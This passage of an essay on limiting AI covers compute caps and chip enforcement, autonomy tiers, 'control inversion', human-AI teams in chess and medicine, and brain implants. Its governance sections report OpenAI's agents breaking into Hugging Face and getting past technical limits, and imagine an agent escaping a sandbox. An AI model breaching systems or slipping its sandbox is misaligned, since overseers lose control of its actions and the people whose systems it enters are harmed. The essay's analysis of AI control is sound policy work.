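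He expects the chips to help with enforcement. Only ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Chip designers could make each chip require regular permission to keep computing, or let it connect only to chips on a list. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

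### Owners who stop deciding

Aguirre thinks even the owner of a superintelligent agent would lose control of it. In a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, it increasingly absorbs power instead of giving power to its owner as a tool does. By control he means that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

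One of Aguirre's arguments is that people would be in a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are. This argument requires the machine to have goals that conflict with its owner's, a premise missing from Vinge's rabbit comparison.

His comparison with a slow chief executive doesn't need that premise. She experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of her company. While she spends what feels like an hour comparing two suppliers, her staff work for 50 hours. They may have to sign a contract before she has finished reading, and after a few missed deadlines they will stop asking her. Her staff then run the company, even though nobody has rebelled and she is still the chief executive.

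She could keep more control by setting limits in advance, such as a maximum payment that the bank enforces automatically. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't need to approve every action if the system has bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures. But it also warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

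It is also debatable whether she has lost anything that matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, rather than dictating what something else does. If the company keeps delivering what she wants, she may still have control in this sense. The paper adds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, which supports Aguirre's decision to regulate weaker agents too.

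### Limits on agency and limits on capability

Other proposals restrict either what AI may do or how capable it may become. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose limiting autonomy, which they rank by how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which functions to call and when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should develop systems that can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance.

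They looked at 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. An agent with access to a bank account can conveniently buy things for its user, but it can also empty the account. They found that some benefits grow too, but saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the error.

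Their evidence comes from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, so it can't show how quickly the risks increase. Their boundary has also become harder to apply. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But an agent confined to a secure sandbox isn't acting beyond its limits, so by the authors' definition it may not be fully autonomous. It could become fully autonomous by finding a hole in the sandbox, without any change by its developers. The authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months after the paper appeared.

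Mitchell and colleagues would accept AGI if people kept some control over it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes limiting capability instead. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 133,000 people have signed the statement, including Bengio. Taken literally, the ban would cover a superintelligent version of his Scientist AI until both conditions were met, even if the system had no goals. It would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they weren't superintelligent.

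In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would exceed people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, but would stay within set limits and have no high degree of autonomy. His proposal therefore restricts agency and, largely, generality. Aguirre would put a passive diagnostic system of this kind in the same tier as AlphaFold. But unlike the legal limits Aguirre proposes, Suleyman's are a company's plans, which Microsoft can change whenever it likes.

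Aguirre would restrict both agency and capability. His caps would apply to a large model even if it only answers questions, and his strict liability rule would depend on a system's autonomy as well as its ability.

### Adding autonomy after release

Restricting what a product can do often works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen. Software that could only report would have returned a list. But another company may be able to restore the missing function with a few lines of code, as Tallinn pointed out in 2011.

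Aguirre answers with definitions that count a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it act, and as passive only if it would remain very limited after modest changes. Regulators would also have to assume that users will remove any safeguards they can from models they can download.

This closes the loophole, but few passive systems would still be exempt. Aguirre could call GPT-4 weak in autonomy because it was poor at long tasks even with a scaffold. The leading models of late 2026 can work for hours with a scaffold, so a chatbot built on one of them would count as autonomous even if its developer sold it without any means of acting. Bengio's predictor might also count as autonomous.

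Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Unless one of these works, his limit on autonomy also limits how capable general systems can be. It would not affect AlphaFold, because no simple scaffold would turn AlphaFold into a general agent.

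### Computation as a measure of ability

The amount of computation a model uses is also a poor guide to what it can do. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, yet it predicts protein structures better than people do. A small system equally good at designing viruses would be far below the caps. Aguirre suggests putting an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

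Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this rate held for the largest models, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years. A company could then train a model as capable as the cap would allow today and barely reach the reporting threshold.

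Aguirre calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy and expects the caps to become harder to maintain. An international agency could lower the caps as methods improve, but doing so would restrict more and more ordinary computers. He mainly wants the caps to allow time for regulation that examines each system's abilities and risks.

Another problem for the proposal is that, as Drexler points out, many small models may do the work of a large one. Aguirre's accounting partly deals with this by adding up the computation used to train every model that contributes to an answer. But inspectors would need to know which models those were, and a company would have little reason to tell them.

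### Rivals who keep building

Vinge thought a ban on superhuman AI would only ensure that someone else built it first. Aguirre wants the US government to begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the cap. It would also tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to join. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

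Chips are easier to monitor than software. Aguirre roughly estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips nearly four months. A government might hide that many chips, but it would first have to obtain them from a handful of suppliers.

*Control Inversion* is also meant to weaken the motive for cheating. If a superintelligent agent absorbs its owner's power, the country that builds it first doesn't keep the advantage. But a country that goes only slightly over the cap might get an AI that is better at hacking or weapons design and that it could still control, so cheating would be most tempting in the early stages. Governments would also have to believe Aguirre's argument, and some may trust their own engineers to keep control.

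To show that states can choose restraint, Aguirre points out that no army has built a force of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. He admits that outsiders have a poor record of preventing great powers from building something they strongly want. Cloned soldiers would also take about 18 years to grow up, whereas a better AI could be useful within months.

### Costly or needless

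Supporters of AGI say it could help end hunger, limit climate change and bring large economic gains. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without it, which he calls "a real cost". He adds that almost everyone will still receive AGI's benefits if people wait until it is safe. That is true only if the wait is short, because about 60 million people die each year. A stronger argument is that much of the benefit doesn't require AGI. Biologists can already use AlphaFold, and Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth.

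The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such limits are mostly unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would strengthen society's defences instead of restricting who can build powerful models, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. But if AI spreads faster than they expect, the defences may come too late.

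*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a ceiling on ability. It argues that the immediate danger is how much control an AI has over critical infrastructure, and that required approvals slow down the most intelligent systems most. Suppose a project needs a permit that takes ten days, and an agent can do the rest of the work while it waits. An agent that needs 90 days for the rest finishes the project in 90 days. An agent that works 100 times faster does the same work in under a day but has to wait until the tenth day for the permit, so it finishes the project only nine times as fast.

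Gwern sees delays of this kind as a reason for companies to remove people, while the paper presents them as a reason for governments to require human approval. The paper tested the idea in a simulation, so the result depends on agents being unable to get around the approvals. OpenAI's agents have got past technical limits, but a bank that requires two signatures on paper may be harder to fool. Unlike Aguirre's caps, such approvals would work the same way however a company had trained its model.

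### What the law required in December 2026

The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China mostly require oversight, risk assessment or disclosure, and none of them sets a general limit on autonomy.

The EU AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" when it defines an AI system, but its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that books train tickets usually isn't, even if it acts more freely. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly require the businesses using these systems to carry out the oversight measures their providers specify. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

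The closest European equivalent to Aguirre's tiers is a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general models. Developers who follow it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, including when it runs in a scaffold with access to other software. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must restrict the model's release or withhold it. The code could keep a dangerous agent off the market, but it sets no maximum level of autonomy, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Aguirre criticizes the EU AI Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

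The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not cap training compute. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. China requires security assessments for many public AI services and labels on AI-generated content.

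Some laws do limit autonomy for particular decisions. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under the AI Act's postponed rules, two people will generally have to confirm a match from a remote facial-recognition system before anyone acts on it. In California, a health insurer may use software to sort claims, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

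## Chess and other teams of humans and machines

In 1993 chess programs could beat almost everyone, and Vinge asked how a person might use one to play even better. He proposed letting human-computer teams into some tournaments. He hoped this would help research on intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped research on AI.

Organisers later held such tournaments, which are a useful test of the enhancement condition. The players had very good tools but no drugs or implants, and some of their opponents were machines playing alone.

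### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside each player. He called this "advanced chess", and in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) he wrote that its aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played by combining the best of man and machine.

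A month before León, Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. At León, with computers, they drew 3–3. In a passage quoted by the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove much, but his explanation is plausible, because a tool that prevents blunders is more help to the player who would have made more of them.

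In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, in which people could form teams and use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

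This became the best-known lesson from chess, and for a few years it was roughly right. A history by Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous freestyle player, counts eight large tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008. But at the second, the program Rybka came third without human help. The organiser, Arno Nickel, wrote that the next tournament would probably allow more time per game, so that people could play "a more constructive role". People already needed extra time to be useful, which is the problem Gwern describes with Amdahl's law.

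For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to analyse 850 performances by freestyle players and 849 by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So although the teams won the prizes, their advantage was uncertain even in their best years.

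### When people stopped adding strength

Popular accounts disagree about when this advantage disappeared. Gwern dates it to about 2007, when teams increasingly lost because a person had made a mistake, sometimes a misplaced click. Results from 2014 suggest that people still helped their teams after that.

In 2014, 30 players entered a 29-round freestyle tournament. In each round they could play as a "centaur" (a person with engines) or let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported the results after 18 rounds. In 96 games against engines, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56 per cent.

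The centaurs owed part of that lead to having the white pieces, and therefore the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 per cent. If the two sides were equally strong, luck alone would produce a split of wins at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs were probably stronger, but not by much. One private engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against them, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

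According to Nickel, people contributed by steering the game into promising positions, exploiting the known weaknesses of an opposing engine, and comparing engines that disagreed. One game shows how hard comparing engines could be. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated both the check and a simpler rook move as draws. He trusted them, played the rook move and reached an equal endgame. While he spent three and a half minutes on the move, his opponent saw from another engine, Komodo, how strong the check was. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find it and Houdini took 80 minutes. Superior chess knowledge alone might not have told Günes which program to believe.

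By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines had almost vanished. Ozymandias calculated performance ratings for that year's largest freestyle tournament in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The highest rating for a full set of results after 20 rounds was 2600, achieved by a player listed as using an engine alone. The best centaur had 2589. With an 11-point advantage, the stronger side would expect to score under 52 per cent. Ozymandias had also corrected for accidents such as slips of the mouse, which mostly hurt people who enter their moves by hand. He still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that the difference was so small it was moot. Another participant disagreed and said he won games by noticing when a position was ripe for an attack.

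Programs have since taken over even the choice between engines, as Tyler Cowen noted in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where a game can last years and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, describes an older win in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn, but Edwards knew it led to an endgame the other side could hold. He chose a different rook move because it led to an endgame he could win, which was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. He writes that engines based on neural networks then changed everything within about two years. He won the world title with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

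The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player had died. Ten people shared the title. Tani (2026) reported that players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws.

These draws don't prove that people add nothing. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and if so, no one can improve on an engine that already defends perfectly. The finals also include no unaided engine for comparison. Scientific research has no such upper limit, so people might remain useful there for longer. But the record shows that an advantage from human judgement can disappear within a few years, even among people who have practised working with machines for decades.

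### Teams outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports 370 results from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

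On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An employer who cared only about the measured result should therefore have used the better partner alone.

The average combines gains and losses. Teams beat people working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Teams also did worse than the better of the two on decisions, where they picked from fixed options, but did 0.19 better when creating something such as a text or image. There were only 34 results for creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

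Nearly all of these experiments gave the person the final decision, and most predate the widespread use of chatbots. The analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone, which is where working together might help most. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Few newer trials have tested all three arrangements. Bean and colleagues tested them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named a likely condition and decided what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People using the same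 models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, and did no better than the control group.

Users often left out important symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions in the replies. The models were from 2024, and people with real symptoms might try harder. But the team lost most of the model's knowledge through poor communication, and a model with more knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix that.

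Dividing the work in advance can avoid this. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women, software graded one group's scans for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, while in the control group two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and took 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial had no group in which software worked alone, so it shows that the software helped radiologists but not whether the radiologists were still needed. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. Those teams gained 0.22 on average, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

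In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities. Those who could consult a capable language model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker one. Even a version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened improved people's forecasts. This trial didn't compare the teams with the model alone either.

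People can also be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the programmers probably did work faster with AI. METR couldn't measure how much faster, because many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

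### Knowing when to overrule

A person who can overrule a machine improves its results only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. To do that, they need knowledge the machine lacks, and they need to recognise the cases where that knowledge matters.

Two experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues show that adding a human to an AI can make the results worse or better. They used the same design, and in both the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

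If people and AI make their mistakes independently, both are wrong about 12 per cent of the time on the hotel reviews (0.45 × 0.27). A team that always knew whom to believe would be right in the other 88 per cent of cases. For the birds, the same calculation gives 95 per cent. Both teams could therefore have beaten the AI easily, but only the people who knew birds could tell when to trust their own judgment.

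This becomes harder as the machine improves. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 81 per cent of the time and the machine does so 99 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the person is right in only about one of every 24 disagreements. Overruling the machine whenever the person feels sure will probably make the team's answers worse, while a person who never overrules it adds nothing. Freestyle players had reached roughly this point by 2017.

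The person can still help if they have information that the machine doesn't. A nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking his tablets, while the software's recommendation is based on him taking them every day. She can safely overrule it, even if she is worse at medicine in general, because she knows why it is wrong. She loses this advantage once someone gives the software the missing information.

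These findings support the proposal to keep AI subhuman more than they first appear to. If the limit holds, people will remain the stronger partner in much of their work, which is where teams gain most. On the many tasks where the AI is better, people may do better to leave the work to it. Good tools can therefore make people considerably more capable while the limit lasts. They offer much less protection if someone breaks it, because people with subhuman tools would then be competing with machines that no longer benefit from human help.

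### Losing the skill to check

Knowing when to overrule a machine takes skill, and using the machine may weaken that skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland that introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

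These doctors were highly experienced, so the fall is worrying. But the study was observational, with only 19 doctors, and different patients came in the two periods. The clinics also became much busier, with nearly 1,400 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit they could perhaps drop. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and later tested all of them without it, would give a clearer answer.

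Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The test came straight after a single session, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

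Chess suggests that the same machine can also teach. Kasparov wrote that a child with a computer has a top-level opponent at home, and that countries with few coaches can now produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, 20 more players had become grandmasters at a younger age than Fischer. They still had to play tournament games without help, so they had good reason to learn from the computer rather than just copy its moves. An office worker whose employer judges only the finished report has much less reason to learn from it.

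### Choosing the goals

One reply is that people don't need to be better than machines at the work, because they still choose the goals. Licklider gave them that role in 1960. Chess can't test this reply, because its rules fix the goal. Outside chess, people know what they want, and the machine may lack that information.

Suppose software advises a man of 70 with slow-growing prostate cancer. It predicts that one operation would extend his life by four months on average, with a one-in-five chance of lasting incontinence. An alternative operation would add two months, with a one-in-20 chance. Medical skill can't settle which he should prefer, and he can choose without knowing how to operate.

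But he does need to understand the options. An average gain of four months may mean that most patients gain nothing and a few gain years. He has to imagine living with incontinence well enough to weigh it against a longer life. He also has to trust the predictions or know someone who can check them, which takes the kind of skill that the Polish doctors may have been losing. He or an adviser must also notice if the software has left out a good alternative, such as having regular tests and delaying surgery, or he will choose between two operations when he may need neither.

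## Brain–computer interfaces and brain emulation

Freestyle chess players read their engines' advice on a screen and answered with a mouse. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have suggested that people will need a much closer connection to computers than this as AI improves. A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, so that a person and a computer can communicate without hands, eyes or voice. Surgeons implant the most capable ones inside the skull.

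### The case for merging

Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes such implants. In an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said the company's long-term aim was a symbiosis of humans and AI through faster communication. He estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. For an AI that can send a trillion bits per second, he said, dealing with a person is "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years.

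Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and wrote that it could involve electrodes in the brain or simply becoming very close friends with a chatbot. According to the technology blog pinishv, he later co-founded Merge Labs, a competitor to Neuralink, but did not plan to run it or invest his own money.

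Both men expect superhuman AI and want people to join it. If AI stayed subhuman, an implant would connect its owner only to a limited machine, so much of the implant's value would have to come from what it does for the brain itself.

### How an implant turns neurons into words

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, each much thinner than a hair, according to the Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’*. A robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons.

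When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand, neurons in her brain still fire, even though the signal never reaches her muscles. Suppose one neuron fires about 40 times a second when she tries to move left and 10 times when she tries to move right. If it fires 37 times in a second, she is probably trying to move left. One neuron is unreliable, so a program called a decoder learns the combined firing patterns of many neurons and moves a cursor accordingly.

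For speech, the electrodes record attempts to move the lips, tongue and larynx. Most decoders first identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a language model then assembles them into sentences, as *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* explains. If the signals fit "bat" and "pat" equally well and the sentence is about cricket, the language model will output "bat". The sentence therefore comes partly from the patient's brain and partly from the language model's statistics on how English sentences usually go.

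### The best results so far

In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant it calls P15 had set a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor to targets, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. Choosing correctly among 1,024 equally likely squares conveys 10 bits, so P15's rate was equivalent to slightly more than one such choice per second. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that the figures come from Neuralink's own technical publication.

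The same publication reported that some users now need to recalibrate their decoders for only about ten minutes a week, a less spectacular improvement that may matter more to patients. They previously needed about ten minutes a day because brain signals drift from day to day. Neuralink reduced the time by training a new model on 50,000 hours of recordings.

Speech decoding has improved faster than cursor control. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Using 256 electrodes, he spoke about 32 words per minute, and the system got 97.5 per cent of them right over more than eight months, according to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). In October 2026 a Neuralink participant reached 75 words per minute with 5.8 per cent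 errors and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). That is roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The Neuralink result comes from one person's first week of use, whereas the Davis system was tested over 248 hours of conversation.

Typing is slower but can be very accurate. A person paralysed by a spinal injury typed 22 words per minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

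Sending information into the brain is much harder. Cochlear implants have for decades stimulated the nerve that carries sound from the ear, and many deaf users can follow speech with them. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Each pulse makes the person see a point of light, and software would arrange many points into a picture from a camera. The company expects the picture to be coarse at first. Nobody can yet use this kind of stimulation to send the meaning of a sentence or a fact about chemistry into the brain.

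Vinge anticipated this difficulty in 1993. He wrote that a connection through the optic pathway might carry about a megabit per second, but only if researchers understood the fine structure of vision and placed an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a new channel to the brain would be harder still, and that just inserting a grid of receivers "certainly won't do it". He suggested connecting animal embryos while their brains were still developing, which shows that he thought ordinary surgery was far from sufficient.

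### Patients first

Everyone in these trials had lost an ability and was trying to regain it. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The best implant users can now match or slightly beat that at one task. This is remarkable for people who can't move their hands, but it gives someone with a working hand very little reason to have brain surgery.

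Healthy people will probably have to wait a long time for these implants. In November 2026 US regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. The trial is open to people with ALS, and the company had treated just over 30 participants by then (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Musk said in 2024 that one might consider implants for augmentation once thousands of people had used them for years at minimal risk. But he wants patients to be able to communicate faster than healthy people, so the first enhanced humans may be people with paralysis.

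Implants can also stop working. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled back from the brain after surgery. A Dutch woman with ALS relied on a different implant for years but gave it up in 2023, probably because the disease had damaged the parts of her brain it recorded from. And a company can stop supporting a device that people still have implanted. After Second Sight abandoned its retinal implants, about 350 users had outdated hardware and little technical help, according to F-NEWS's *Musk verspricht Telepathie per Hirnchip* (2026).

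Musk's own forecasts leave little time for this. In July 2026 he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford study controlled a cursor at 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record has roughly tripled in the nine years since. It would have to rise another 88,000-fold to reach a megabit per second by 2029.

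### How much does a person have to say?

A faster implant helps only if a person's brain can produce or absorb information faster than their body allows. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that it can. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they surveyed activities from typing to memory contests and found that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter adds only about one bit because English is so predictable.

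Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sequence of sounds and about 13 for the choice of words, both far below a megabit per second.

If Zheng and Meister are right, Neuralink's cursor record is already close to the limit. That would explain why people score about as well with a mouse as with an implant, since the brain has to choose the targets in both cases. But the task could also explain the similar scores, because both groups have to find a square on a screen before they can select it.

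Implants may already be able to record information faster than patients can use it. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, reported over 200 bits per second for an implant from Paradromics, another of Neuralink's competitors. This preclinical benchmark measures how much information the device can extract from brain tissue, not how fast a patient could write. Vinge thought that 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and present implants help people at about a tenth of that rate.

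*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all the evidence for the estimate of 10 bits per second comes from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so it can't rule out that a new kind of output would be faster. The most likely exceptions are thoughts that don't begin as words. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) gives the example of a mugging victim who may picture the attacker's face clearly and still need an hour to describe it to a police artist. An implant that could read the picture directly would save most of that hour. The neuroscientist Lee Miller told the magazine that it was "folly" to expect two wired brains to do better than speech in ordinary conversation.

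### Reading an agent's log

Keeping up with AI also means understanding what it has done. Suppose an agent AI spends the night correcting a charity's accounts and produces a log of 120,000 words. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that rate, the charity's treasurer would need more than eight hours to read the log, and by then the agent could have produced another one.

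A brain–computer link might deliver the text to her ten times faster. If she spends 50 of the 500 minutes scrolling and moving her eyes, and the other 450 understanding what she reads, the link would cut the 50 minutes to five, and the log would still take her 455 minutes. Amdahl's law applies again. Her comprehension is the slow step, so even an infinitely fast link would leave her with 450 minutes of work.

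A link that made her *understand* ten times faster would cut the job to 50 minutes, but that would be a change to her thinking rather than to the connection. People can understand speech somewhat faster than it is usually spoken. Musk and many others listen to podcasts at one and a half or two times normal speed, though nobody can follow them at a thousand times.

The treasurer could instead avoid surgery by asking for a 1,200-word summary, which she could read in five minutes. She would then have to trust whatever wrote the summary, which was Armstrong's worry about tool AI. A faster link would help her check suspicious entries against the full log, but only if she knew which entries were suspicious.

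### Bostrom's objections, and a better use for implants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of brain implants more safely by using computers outside their bodies, since brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding. He also argued that sending the brain more data would hardly speed up thought, because the eye already sends it nearly 10 million bits per second and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. To speed up thought, engineers would also have to upgrade the parts of the brain that make sense of the data. Those parts make up nearly all of the brain, so the engineers would end up building an artificial general intelligence, which could run just as well outside a skull.

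Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from each other. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing things. The neurons that respond to "kidney" in a surgeon's brain have no counterparts in the same places in a student's. An implant would have to translate between the two brains, as language already partly does, and Bostrom suspected that this would be as hard as building a general AI.

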